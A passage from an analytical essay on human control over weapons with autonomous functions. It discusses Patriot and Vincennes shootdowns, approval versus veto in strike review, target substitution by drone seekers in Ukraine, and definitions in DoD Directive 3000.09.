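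The board, which advises the Pentagon, found that operators had learned to trust software designed for heavy missile attacks, and called for more operator control. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, adds that operational tests had already shown the system misclassifying aircraft, but that operators' training never covered this problem. Hawley concludes that "uncritical acquiescence" to a system's recommendations is not effective human supervision.

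After the second shootdown, the Air Force withdrew the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. This made commitment a human decision again. Hawley thinks the resulting delay would often have left too little time to intercept a ballistic missile, but luckily no more missiles came.

The trouble lay partly in how the Army used Patriot. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's CSET, compares the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis and finds that doctrine, training and certification can lead organisations to use the same technology quite differently. Good practice doesn't eliminate mishaps, though. Fabey's *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea in December 2024. Both aviators ejected safely.

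### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the crew of the ship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 misread correct data from their combat system. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) reconstructs the engagement almost second by second from the ship's recordings.

The cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off at 06:47 GMT from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. About three minutes later the crew picked up a brief military IFF signal, possibly from another aircraft on the ground, and someone announced that the airliner was an F-14 fighter. It did not answer repeated radio warnings. At 06:51 the captain, Will Rogers, told his superiors that he intended to fire at 20 nautical miles unless the aircraft turned away. They agreed but told him to warn it first.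 When the aircraft came within 20 miles, Rogers held fire because the ship had detected no radar signals from it.

A console operator then began reporting that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. It was climbing, and the operator's own display would have shown this. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which a person already convinced of a story rejects data that contradict it. Rogers's air-defence adviser passed the reports on without checking the readout in front of him. At 06:54 Rogers turned the firing key.

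Admiral William Crowe, then Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify aircraft types, and that this was "still a matter for human judgment". Some later accounts nevertheless credit Aegis with identifying the airliner as civilian. The system had accurate height and course data and a civilian-type IFF code, from which a person could have worked out that the aircraft was civilian. But the large screens in front of Rogers couldn't show altitude, so he depended on what people told him.

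Senior officers disagreed about how much the false reports mattered. General George Crist of Central Command thought that the last one "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted that altitude was decisive, since an unidentified aircraft was still approaching the ship and ignoring warnings. Crist censured the adviser, but the Secretary of Defense had the censure withdrawn.

Rogers's commitment was a terrible mistake, but he clearly made it himself. He knew that turning the key would destroy the aircraft, he had already chosen once to wait, and he could have stopped the strike by refusing. His final window was less than a minute by Crist's estimate, no longer than the Tornado battery's, so its length does not explain the difference between the cases. But Rogers had known about the aircraft for about four minutes and had people beside him whom he could question.

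### What an approver can catch

Rogers had one aircraft to judge, but an officer who reviews software proposals may have dozens of targets. In the earlier example, the software sent the officer 19 valid proposals and about 20 wrong ones. Suppose that the officer accepts every valid proposal and rejects 60% of the wrong ones:

Wrong strikes: 20 × 0.4 = 8

All strikes: 19 + 8 = 27

Share of strikes that are wrong: 8 ÷ 27 ≈ 30%

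This officer has prevented 12 wrong strikes, a large gain, but three strikes in ten still hit something they should not. To reduce that to one in twenty, the officer would have to reject about 95% of the wrong proposals while approving every valid one.

At 40 proposals an hour, the officer has 90 seconds for each. That rate is plausible, since US and Israeli forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war on Iran, or about 42 an hour, although many people shared that work. In 90 seconds the officer has to look at the image, compare it with the label, check what else is nearby, consider other ways of dealing with the target, and answer. The officer could spend 20 seconds on each of 30 easy cases, which would leave five minutes for each of the ten doubtful ones. But the officer will probably treat a lorry that closely resembles a radar as an easy case.

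Switching from approval to veto changes the result even if the officer works just as carefully. Suppose the officer has time to review only three-quarters of the proposals, and the unreviewed quarter contains the same mix as the rest. The unreviewed proposals lapse if each one needs approval, but go ahead if the officer has only a veto.

| Rule | Valid targets struck | Wrong targets struck | Share of strikes that are wrong |
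|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | About 14 | 6 | 30% |
| Veto | 19 | 11 | 37% |

Under the veto rule, the weapon hits all the valid targets, but the number of wrong targets it hits nearly doubles. That may be a sensible trade-off for missile defence, because a missed missile can kill the people the battery protects. An attack on a parked radar can usually wait for another look, so a veto rule seems hard to justify there.

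### Decisive or nominal

There is a good case for treating approval as the decisive act. No strike happens without it. It is also the last point at which new facts, such as a bus that has just stopped beside the radar, can easily change the decision, and people are legally expected to cancel an attack when such facts come to light. Whoever approves the strike also considers together the questions that earlier staff handled separately, including whether the target is worth striking. Even the hurried officer in the example prevents most of the wrong strikes.

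The fact that a strike needs someone's approval doesn't show that the person decided much, since a strike also needs a technician to fuel the aircraft. Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) recalls a radiation-therapy machine that kept halting with obscure error messages, so operators pressed P to proceed dozens or hundreds of times a day. When a real malfunction occurred, one operator restarted the machine several times and unknowingly gave a patient repeated overdoses. The operator could have stopped the treatment, but after so many meaningless halts, pressing the key no longer reflected any judgement about whether to continue.

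Patriot had a similar problem. In Hawley's experience, officials would declare a system under "positive human control" when there was little more than a "warm body" at the console. Hawley considers an automated system with an inadequately trained crew to be fully automated in practice.

Merel Ekelhof, a legal scholar who studied targeting through interviews and conversations with more than fifty practitioners, questions whether there is one decisive act. Ekelhof's post on the Red Cross's law blog, ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2018), describes an F-16 pilot sent to bomb a military compound on a cloudy, rainy night. Before take-off, intelligence staff, lawyers and a commander have approved the target and estimated the harm to civilians. The pilot flies to the right area, and the aircraft's computer suggests when to release the satellite-guided bombs. The pilot presses the switch, probably without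 ever seeing the compound. The pilot never gathers intelligence about the target or analyses the law.

Article 36, a British campaign group, argues that pressing a fire button on a computer's cue "without cognitive clarity or awareness" is not human control in any substantive sense. By that standard, this ordinary mission by a piloted aircraft might fail. Ekelhof replies that control is spread over many people and earlier phases, so the pilot is the wrong place to look for it. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) shows that in NATO, governments approve broad sets of targets before the military planning cycle starts. Staff then develop, check and rank individual targets, often before anyone has considered which weapon to use. Ekelhof cites an estimate that intelligence personnel do 85 to 90% of the work.

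CNA gives a practical reason to favour earlier decisions. In Afghanistan, troops under pressure mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men. From 2009 the international force there made some of these judgements during planning instead, for example by recording what normal civilian life looked like in an area before an operation. CNA's analysis suggests that this reduced civilian casualties with no apparent harm to the missions.

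Some advocates of "meaningful human control" say they never meant only the final decision to fire. An essay from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law argues that the idea covers the systems, processes and doctrines around an attack as well as the engagement itself. If so, Ekelhof disagrees with them less than it first appears.

Ekelhof's evidence shows convincingly that the last person in the chain may decide very little, but someone else may still commit to the attack. In the F-16 case, the commander who approved the compound committed to striking it, and the pilot, who kept some power to refuse, carried out that decision. Many people may share responsibility for the details, but there was still a point after which bombs would fall unless someone intervened.

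Early commitment is also risky because the facts can change. It suits a fixed compound whose use is well known, provided that somebody keeps checking that use. At Minab, a chain of people handled a target whose file was years out of date, and each could assume that someone earlier had verified it. Spreading control over many people helps only if somebody is responsible for the final check and has enough information to make it.

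### When an approval is a decision

Researchers have tried to list what a person needs in order to approve an attack. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2022) condenses proposals from 2013 to 2021 into five elements, the first of which is awareness. Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway* objects that awareness adds nothing to the law of armed conflict, which already requires attackers to gather information. That is a fair objection to a new legal rule, but it matters less here, because an approval given in ignorance may be unlawful and still be the only approval the attack received.

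The cases suggest four conditions for calling an approval a decision to strike:

1. The approver knows that the act will release force, and against which object or group.
2. As with identification, the approver would probably notice a serious error in the proposal, and would change the answer because of it.
3. The approver can realistically choose something else, such as waiting or asking for another look, without punishment for doing so.
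4. Refusal stops the strike, and the proposal does not simply go to another officer who will say yes.

The tactical director in the F/A-18 case failed the first condition. The Patriot crew in the Tornado case met the first and fourth but fell short on the second, because they had almost nothing to test the computer's label against. Whether they met the third is debatable, since they could wait only by risking their lives. Rogers met the first, third and fourth. Whether he met the second is less clear, because a nearby display showed the correct altitude but the people he relied on were misreporting it.

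An approval rate alone does not show whether the second condition holds. A careful officer will approve nearly all proposals if 98% of them are right, but an officer who approves nearly all of them when half are wrong is not checking. A commander could test this by adding a few known errors to training exercises and counting how many the officer catches.

A system diagram of variant B would not show whether the officer's approval was a decision or only nominal. If the officer had a current image, several minutes, a drone that could circle for another look and a commander who accepted refusals, the approval was a decision, even though it was wrong. It was nominal if the officer had only the software's label and 90 seconds, and knew that refusals led to awkward questions.

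In Variant D, by contrast, the activation could not have been an approval of the strike on the lorry, because no person or system had yet found the lorry. It could still have been a genuine decision to release a weapon within certain limits, because the person could know the area, the time limit, the stored description and the likely traffic, and could have kept the munition on the ground.

Those limits largely determine how close this comes to choosing a target. The radar truck has driven away, so any match will be wrong. If the munition wrongly matches 2% of other vehicles, as the software in the earlier example did, and each error is independent, the chance of at least one false match among n vehicles is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. That is about 18% with ten vehicles in the area and about 87% with a hundred. A person who activates the munition over an empty valley for ten minutes has decided nearly everything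 about what it can hit, while someone who activates it over a busy road for an hour has accepted a high chance of hitting a vehicle that the munition's software selects.

A radio link would add a human veto to variant D by letting someone see which target the munition had chosen and call off the attack. The lorry's safety would then depend on that person noticing the error in time and on the link still working.

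## When terminal guidance becomes target selection

In variant A, an officer chose the radar, but the missile's seeker shifted to a passing lorry in the last seconds. Terminal guidance has been the least disputed of the four stages, yet a seeker that switches from one vehicle to another is selecting a target as well as steering, at least for a moment.

### How homing works

A homing weapon repeats a cycle many times a second. Its seeker measures the direction to the target, a computer compares that with the weapon's course, and fins or motors correct the difference. Heat-seeking missiles follow a hot spot, and anti-radar munitions follow radar pulses. A laser-guided bomb follows a spot of laser light that someone shines on the target from the air or ground.

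The AI-guided attack drones in Ukraine mostly follow an image. In the simplest version, software stores the patch of the picture under the pilot's cursor and looks for the closest match in each new frame, without any information about what the object is. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes Russia's cheap Molniya drone similarly. Once the operator locks it onto a target, the drone follows a moving object that stands out from the background, but it cannot tell an armoured vehicle from anything else.

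More advanced seekers also use a neural network trained on types of object, so they can pick up a target again after it passes through a shadow or behind trees. This makes the lock more reliable, but it also changes what the weapon can do after losing the lock. With only a stored patch of pixels, a seeker has little to search for. If it can recognise tanks, it can look for any tank, and where there are several it may lock onto one the operator didn't choose.

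A seeker can lock on to a target before or after launch. In lock-on before launch, the seeker is already tracking the target when the weapon leaves, so a person has seen the object the weapon is following. In lock-on after launch, the weapon flies to a place and the seeker starts looking there. The person may have seen the target earlier, perhaps through another aircraft's camera, and the weapon finds an object where the person expected one. Both Directive 3000.09 and the ICRC treat this difference as important.

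The distinction between lock-on before and after launch is less clear for small attack drones, because the pilot usually launches the drone long before choosing a target. It matters more whether the pilot sees the object before handing control to the drone. The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes a Ukrainian crew attacking a warehouse with a Bumblebee, a drone from a venture led by former Google chief Eric Schmidt. The pilot and navigator checked the building against a map, locked on and flipped a switch. The drone lost its radio link on the way down but still hit the building. In practice this was lock-on before launch, although the drone had been in the air for some time.

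A test in western Ukraine came closer to lock-on after launch. According to the Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*, a reconnaissance drone photographed a car from every angle and sent the pictures to a cheap attack drone, which flew to find the car. Rain blurred the attack drone's camera and sent it off course for about 20 minutes, but it recovered without help and reached the car. The drone was looking for one particular car, though it is unclear whether it could have distinguished it from another of the same model.

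### Identity, substitution and recall

Three questions help separate terminal guidance from target selection. Is the object the weapon strikes the one the person chose (identity)? If the seeker loses that object, may the weapon strike a different one (substitution)? Can anyone still call the weapon off (recall)?

In the substitution question, "may" refers to what designers and users allow. If smoke confuses a seeker and it shifts from the radar to the lorry, it has malfunctioned. If its designers built it to attack the nearest lorry-sized object after losing its lock, it has worked as intended, and it is hard to call that steering. The driver dies in both cases, but an inquiry would have to question different people.

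| Weapon | Does it strike the object a person chose? | May it take a substitute? | Can anyone call it off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser-guided bomb | Yes, while the laser spot stays on the object | No | To some extent, by moving the spot |
| Fire-and-forget missile, locked on before launch | Usually | Not by design, but the seeker may shift | Usually not |
| Switchblade 600, earlier versions | Yes, as reported | Not as reported | While the radio link lasts |
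| Operation Spiderweb drones | Yes if a pilot steered, unclear if the signal failed | Unclear | While the radio link lasted |
| Harpy | No, a person chose a type of radar | Any matching radar will do | Usually described as no, for the original version |
| V2U | Reportedly not | Reportedly yes | Not in versions without a modem |

With a laser-guided bomb, someone keeps a laser pointed at the target until impact. If the laser fails, the bomb has nothing to follow and falls wherever its course takes it. If a bus pulls up at the target, the operator can move the laser spot to an empty field, provided the bomb still has enough height and speed to follow. This is about as much control as a guided weapon allows, but the bomb will still hit the wrong building if the operator points the laser at it, and The New York Times notes that such bombs have often struck the wrong places.

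A crew that fires a fire-and-forget missile gives up the ability to recall it so that they can turn away and survive. The operator of a Switchblade 600, an American munition that circles before it dives, loses that ability only if the radio link fails. Just Security reports that earlier versions could keep pursuing a selected target after losing the connection, though operators mostly flew them by hand until the final dive. Losing contact with the operator is different from losing contact with the target, though people often talk about them as if they were the same. The substitution problem arises when a weapon loses its target. A Switchblade that loses contact with its operator can still hit the object the operator chose.

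### Operation Spiderweb

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service attacked Russian bomber bases with small drones, officially 117 of them, that it had smuggled nearby in trucks. Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) quotes the service's statement that some drones lost signal and used AI to continue along a planned route, each to a "specifically designated target". Janes, a defence intelligence company, thinks operators probably steered the final attacks by hand.

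Just Security goes further, writing that the drones could identify and prioritise targets on their own after losing the signal. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web Shows Future Drone Warfare* mentions reports that Ukraine trained some of the software on images of Russian aircraft in Ukrainian museums. Such training would help a drone recognise a type of bomber, but not one particular bomber. These accounts fit the official statement if a pilot had picked an aircraft before the link failed, but if no one had, the software must have picked one.

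Janes counts twelve aircraft destroyed: eleven long-range bombers, which were the raid's main targets, and one An-12 transport. It is unclear whether a pilot chose the transport. But nearly every aircraft parked on a military airbase is a lawful target, so switching targets there matters much less than it would on a public road.

### Harpy and V2U

The Harpy's user chooses a type of radar and an area, not an individual object that the weapon could replace with another. Just Security describes it as arguably an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition. Its seeker has an advantage over a camera because it would have ignored the delivery lorry in the example, which sent out no radar pulses. However, the Harpy could still have attacked the radar while a bus stood next to it.

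The evidence on Russia's V2U, a small attack drone that first saw combat in February 2025, is harder to assess. Ukrainian military intelligence wrote in June 2025 that the drone could search for and select targets by itself. According to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025), a pilot could also control it through a mobile-phone network.

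Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist who has examined recovered V2Us, described an attack by seven of them on the village of Velykyi Burluk in May 2025. He said the drones detected vehicles near a parcel depot and people at a market, formed a circle and dived. According to Long War Journal, if the account is accurate, the software may have failed to distinguish civilian from military vehicles, or the Russians may have programmed it to attack civilian vehicles because Ukrainian troops often use them.

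CSIS's report on Russia cites what appears to be the same attack as a sign of autonomous target selection. According to the report, V2Us intercepted in June and July 2025 still carried modems, and ones without modems appeared in October and November. A pilot could therefore have been guiding at least some of the seven in May.

The evidence for the later version is better. Beskrestnov said that at least three recovered drones had no modem, according to Mezha's *Enemy AI drone V2U now able to operate completely without communication*. Without a modem, nobody could have called the drones off, but they may not have chosen their own targets. They might have flown to fixed coordinates or looked for one object that a person had picked in advance.

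Specialists have not agreed on whether any fielded drone is fully autonomous. CSIS's report on Russia calls the V2U "likely" fully autonomous. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) says that no one has fielded a drone with true end-to-end autonomy, though Russia is closest, but it says a few pages later that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. In December 2025, The New York Times knew of no drone in the war that automated every step of a mission. The newer V2Us seem likely to be fully autonomous.

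Ukraine may have let drones select their own targets at least once. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* relays a Ukrainian drone maker's account of a one-off test in 2024, in which the drones had no radio link and sent no video. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said. Small Wars Journal (2026) argues that such attacks make the chain of responsibility harder to reconstruct. It is harder to establish why a particular soldier died, but it should be fairly easy to find out who released ten drones under that rule.

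### When another vehicle is in view

The danger of substitution depends on what else the seeker can see. Suppose that the radar truck drives behind a building and the seeker loses it. Other vehicles are scattered around at an average of 0.5 per square kilometre, and the seeker has 0.4 square kilometres in view. The average number of other vehicles in view is then 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. If the vehicles are placed independently of each other, the chance of seeing none is e^(−0.2), so:

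P(at least one other vehicle) = 1 − e^(−0.2) ≈ 18%

Delay increases this chance because the truck may keep moving while nothing is tracking it. A circle of 0.4 square kilometres has a radius of about 360 metres. If the truck can drive at 30 km/h, the radius of the area where it might be grows by 500 metres a minute.

| Time without contact | Area to search | Chance of at least one other vehicle |
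|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 km² | 18% |
| 10 seconds | 0.6 km² | 26% |
| 30 seconds | 1.2 km² | 44% |
| 1 minute | 2.3 km² | 68% |
| 2 minutes | 5.8 km² | 94% |

Real traffic bunches on roads, so these figures are too high for open fields and too low for a main road. They also give only the chance that another vehicle is present, and whether the weapon hits it depends on the seeker. Suppose the radar truck is back in view and the seeker picks at random among the vehicles in view. It would pick the wrong one about 9% of the time with no delay and about 67% of the time after two minutes. If the seeker can recognise the radar and wrongly matches only 2% of other vehicles to it, the chance of at least one false match is about 0.4% with no delay and 6% after two minutes.

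Recognition therefore makes the weapon much less likely to hit a bystander, but it also enables the weapon to choose its target. Banning all recognition software in seekers would remove some of that choice and might well kill more people. Limiting the search would make more sense. The weapon could stop searching and crash somewhere empty if it doesn't find its target again within a few seconds or a few hundred metres. An army short of drones will dislike that rule because it wastes drones that might have hit something useful.

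Demonstrations don't always test whether the software will substitute one target for another. The New York Times watched a drone with software from NORDA Dynamics, a Ukrainian company, chase a black SUV along farm tracks for half an hour, whatever the driver did. The SUV was alone, so the software never had to tell it apart from passing traffic or parked cars.

### Why drones in Ukraine finish attacks alone

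Jamming is the main reason for the spread of last-phase autonomy. A pilot normally steers an attack drone by radio while watching its video feed, and a jammer near the target cuts that connection when the pilot needs it most. Hills and the curve of the Earth can also cut it when a drone flies low at long range. Pavlov and Hunder (2025), in *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, quote a pilot called Mex, who hit what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 kilometres away and said the strike would have been impossible without the software.

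In NORDA's system, the pilot flies the drone most of the way, puts a cursor on an object, checks a magnified picture of it and approves the attack. The software then takes over, though the pilot can override it as long as the link works. Other systems seem to do more of the aiming. Mex said his had a "memory bank" of motorcycles, cars and so on, and if he set a mark from two or three kilometres away, it would adjust to the car. This corrects his aim if he has already seen the car, but if his mark falls between two cars, the software chooses which one the drone will hit.

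Estimates of how widely armies use this technology have changed quickly:

- CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, a year in which it built nearly two million drones.
- Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) judged that neither side was using such drones at scale by early June 2025.
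- By the end of that year NORDA alone had supplied more than 50,000 modules, according to The New York Times, although drones under full human control were still far more common and caused most of the wounds.
- Rozouvan (2026), in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, cites a defence source who said that Ukraine had used that many Hornets in three months, and that most of the strikes used AI guidance and targeting.

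Russia has gone in the same direction with simpler equipment. CSIS's report on Russia says that all mass-produced Molniyas now have basic homing software, and puts launches of one model at about 2,200 in September 2025. The report expresses more doubt about the Lancet, a costlier Russian drone. One Lancet operator said that an AI feature "takes over and does the job" at the end, but Ukrainian specialists who studied footage of one strike credited to the drone thought a person had probably steered it. Even with footage, experts can find it hard to tell whether a person or software was steering.

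Claimed success rates for AI-guided drones are similar, at roughly 70% to 80%. In 2024 a Ukrainian official told Reuters that most units' hit rates had fallen to between 30% and 50%, with new pilots as low as 10%, and predicted about 80% with AI, figures that Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine rolls out dozens of AI systems* carried. CSIS's study of Ukraine, which draws on interviews with officials and manufacturers, reports an increase from 10–20% to 70–80%. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company The Fourth Law makes guidance modules, told the Kyiv Independent that one brigade's preliminary results had risen from 20% to 80%. DroneXL's *Eric Schmidt AI Drones Hit 70% Kill Rate Ukraine* (2026) reports a rate above 70% for Schmidt's drones. A Russian Telegram channel credited the Hornet with more than 80%, according to Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*.

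Most of these numbers come from people who make, sell or buy the drones. The Russian channel has less reason to promote the drones, though it may have reason to exaggerate the threat. It is also unclear whether the rates include drones that crashed before they could lock on. Ukrainian technicians told The New York Times that AI-guided weapons tend to be brittle and less accurate than weapons under skilled human control. AI can still help a great deal, because the alternative at the front is often a pilot whose screen has gone blank. A large improvement under jamming seems likely, but 80% is better read as a good result than as an average.

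Whatever the true hit rate, it might count a drone that hits a substitute as a success. This matters more as software takes over marking targets. The Kyiv Independent saw no chance that Ukraine would soon let its deep-strike drones select their own targets, because the drones spend so long over Russian cities. Yet Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026) relays a ministry description of long-range drones that recognise a type of military equipment, place the tracking marker themselves and dive. If a person has chosen a depot and the drone picks a vehicle inside it, this resembles variant C. Ukraine's stated policy requires a human to make any decision to strike, and this case may comply if choosing the depot counts as that decision.

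### Is it different from a bullet?

Azhnyuk's drones fly the last 500 metres by themselves after a pilot has picked the target. In NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026), he calls them "just sort of calculators", no more likely to rise up than a warehouse of artillery shells. A respectable argument supports the remark. A soldier who fires a rifle can't call the bullet back or control the wind, and nobody thinks the bullet chose anything. Guidance only brings the result closer to what the shooter wanted. An unguided shell fired at the radar would probably have endangered the traffic on the road more than the homing missile did.

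One reply is that a bullet arrives almost at once, while a guided weapon may fly long enough for the facts to change. Early NORDA modules could guide the last 400 metres of an attack, and by summer 2025 newer ones could guide the last 2,000. At an assumed speed of 100 km/h, the time under the module's guidance grew from about 14 seconds to 72. In 72 seconds a bus can stop beside the radar, or the crew can come out with their hands up. The photographed-car method would extend the distance to a hundred kilometres or more.

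Time alone doesn't turn guidance into target selection. A cruise missile may fly towards fixed coordinates for an hour without selecting a target. The long flight puts a heavier burden on the person who launches it, who has to judge what will be at those coordinates when it arrives or keep some means of calling it off. If a drone keeps the same truck in view for 72 seconds, its pilot has taken a larger version of the risk a rifleman takes.

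The comparison with a bullet fails because a seeker can substitute one target for another. A bullet that misses continues along its line, so a soldier can check what lies behind the target before firing. A seeker that takes a substitute steers accurately onto something the shooter may never have seen, as the Patriot interceptor did with Lieutenant White's jet. To take the same precaution as the soldier, the shooter would have to check everything in the area that the seeker might accept, and that area grows with every second the weapon searches. A long interval is therefore most dangerous when the weapon is allowed to search for another target.

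Peter Asaro, a philosopher and vice chair of the Stop Killer Robots campaign, told The New York Times that the capacity to select targets autonomously "is a moral line that should not be crossed." The Bumblebee that hit the warehouse seems to be on the permitted side, because two people had chosen the building. A long-range drone that places its own marker is much closer to the line, and probably over it if people chose only the area.

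Variant A could be either terminal guidance or target selection. If the missile stayed locked on the radar until the lorry drove across its view, and its designers never meant it to accept any other target, the driver's death is much like one from a stray bullet. If the missile lost the radar, searched for a minute and locked onto the lorry as the best match, its software selected the lorry in place of the radar the officer had chosen.

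## The selection test in DoD Directive 3000.09

American policy on autonomous weapons depends on the difference between steering towards a target and selecting one. Directive 3000.09 sets the rules for building and using weapons with autonomous functions. The Pentagon first issued it in November 2012, and Horowitz calls that version the world's first policy on autonomous weapons. The latest public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), replaced the 2012 version in January 2023. Both versions classify a weapon by whether a person or the weapon itself selects the targets.

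### Who selects the target

Under the 2023 text, a weapon system is autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets" without further action by an operator. This includes operator-supervised weapons, which select and engage targets by themselves, though an operator can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. Patriot's automatic mode, in which a human can veto an engagement, fits this description.

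A semi-autonomous weapon system is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A specific target group is a discrete set, such as a particular formation of tanks or a particular flotilla, rather than a model of tank, however narrowly described.

A weapon can carry out much of an engagement itself and still count as semi-autonomous. It may acquire, track and identify potential targets, point them out to operators, rank the selected ones, time its own fire and home in on them, as long as an operator controls the decision to select a target or group of targets. Missiles that lock on after launch also qualify if troops follow procedures that make it as likely as possible that the seeker will find only selected targets when it switches on.

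The directive's stated aim is to make unintended engagements rarer and less harmful. An unintended engagement is the use of force against "persons or objects that commanders or operators did not ..." as targets. The term also covers collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The Pentagon promises to keep the risk to "acceptable levels" rather than the lowest possible level, which would require never firing. It doesn't specify who decides what is acceptable.

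Here is how the definitions apply to the four variants of the strike on the radar:

| Variant | Class of weapon | Who selected? | Was hitting the lorry an unintended engagement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Semi-autonomous | An officer selected the radar | Yes |
| B | Semi-autonomous | An officer approved the software's proposal | Probably, though the officer did approve a strike on that vehicle |
| C | Semi-autonomous, if the three named vehicles are a specific target group | An officer selected the group | Yes, the lorry was not in the group |
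| D | Autonomous | The munition | Yes |

The boundary falls between variants C and D. In C, the munition picks which vehicle in the group to hit, but this is not target selection under the directive because a person has already selected the group.

Variant B is harder because the officer intended to strike the vehicle at those coordinates but did not intend to strike a lorry. The directive's wording doesn't settle whether the engagement was unintended, but that is the sensible reading, since it would be odd for a policy meant to prevent mistakes to leave out mistaken identity.

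Even a hurried approval by the officer keeps the weapon in the semi-autonomous class, because the definition sets no minimum time or evidence. An officer who sees a red marker for a few seconds counts the same as one who studies a current image. The directive requires displays that help operators make "informed and appropriate decisions", but its specific requirements cover only what the machine is doing, what the operator must do, and how to switch functions on and off. A display could meet all of them without showing the officer anything that would reveal a wrong label.

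### What changed between 2012 and 2023

Garamone (2023) announced for the Pentagon, in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, that the core of the directive was unchanged. Horowitz, whose office had rewritten it, told reporters that the new version "doesn't change the approval requirements", according to Breaking Defense. That is a fair summary, but the new version differs in several ways from the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012).

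| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Target selection | The "determination" that a target or group "is to be engaged" | The "identification" of a target or group "for engagement" |
| The person | "Human operator" | "Operator" |
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, area and other relevant constraints |
| Lost communications | An explicit rule for semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms | No separate rule |
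| Supervised defence without senior review | Of manned bases and platforms | Also of drones and uncrewed vessels |
| What testing must achieve | "Ensure" that weapons work as expected | Give "sufficient confidence" that they do |

The new definition of target selection is less clear than the old one. The old definition referred to determining that a target is to be engaged, which is plainly a decision and corresponds to commitment. The new one refers to identification, which sounds like the stage before, and a semi-autonomous weapon is allowed to identify "potential targets". Only the words "for engagement" distinguish selection from that permitted identification. On a strict reading, the software in variant B selected the lorry when it marked it as something to strike, and the officer only agreed. The drafters probably didn't mean this, since the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon still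 refers to the operator's "decision to select". But an engineer who looked up only "target selection" could misunderstand.

Both versions of the directive define an operator as a person, so dropping "human" before "operator" doesn't let software count as an operator.

The rule on lost communications would have mattered in Ukraine. The 2012 version required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to ensure that a weapon cut off from its operator would not select new targets by itself. Removing the rule may have little practical effect, because under both versions a drone that can do this normally needs approval from senior officials. Still, the old text explicitly covered jamming, when a military is most tempted to let the drone choose its own targets.

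Horowitz's remark about approvals also needs a qualification. The 2012 rules exempted supervised guns from senior review only when they defended manned bases or platforms, so a gun defending a robot boat needed review. Under the 2023 rules, that gun needs no senior review if it fires only at materiel such as drones or missiles.

### Human judgment without a loop

Both versions require designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but neither defines the phrase. Just Security cites a 2016 American statement to the United Nations saying that the vagueness is deliberate because the right level depends on where and how a weapon operates. Horowitz explains the phrase as an informed human decision before the use of force. By that reading, a commander who sends a weapon to hunt for bombers in a war zone may have exercised enough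 judgment without seeing any particular bomber.

The directive does not require a human in the loop, although officials keep saying that it does. In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against drones, said that under existing policy "you have to have a human within the decision cycle". Gregory Allen's CSIS commentary, *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, called this claim "simply wrong". Allen found it remarkable that an officer in charge of such defences thought the policy banned a kind of autonomy that it exempts even from senior review.

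A defence official repeated the mistake as recently as June 2026, telling NOTUS for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". That may describe how American forces behave today, but it does not describe the policy, and the military could drop a practice much more easily than a rule.

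In an interview with Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Horowitz answers that people are looking for the safeguard in the wrong document. He says the directive covers how the Pentagon develops and fields weapons, while the law of war and separate military policy keep people involved in the use of force, and these apply to a bow and arrow as much as to a drone. This is mostly right, though the directive does contain some rules on use. Commanders must use each weapon in line with its design, testing and approval, and must get senior approval before using it in a mode that requires such approval.

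None of these rules determines who answers for an unintended engagement. People who authorise, direct or operate a weapon must act with "appropriate care" and obey the law. Under one of the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which the directive incorporates, personnel remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI. That covers the designer, the tester, the official who signed the approval, the commander and the operator, but does not divide responsibility among them. If one of them neglected a duty, an inquiry could find out which, and the requirement for auditable technology should help. The directive does not establish who is responsible if all of them met its requirements and the munition in variant D still hit the lorry.

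### Reviews, exemptions and exclusions

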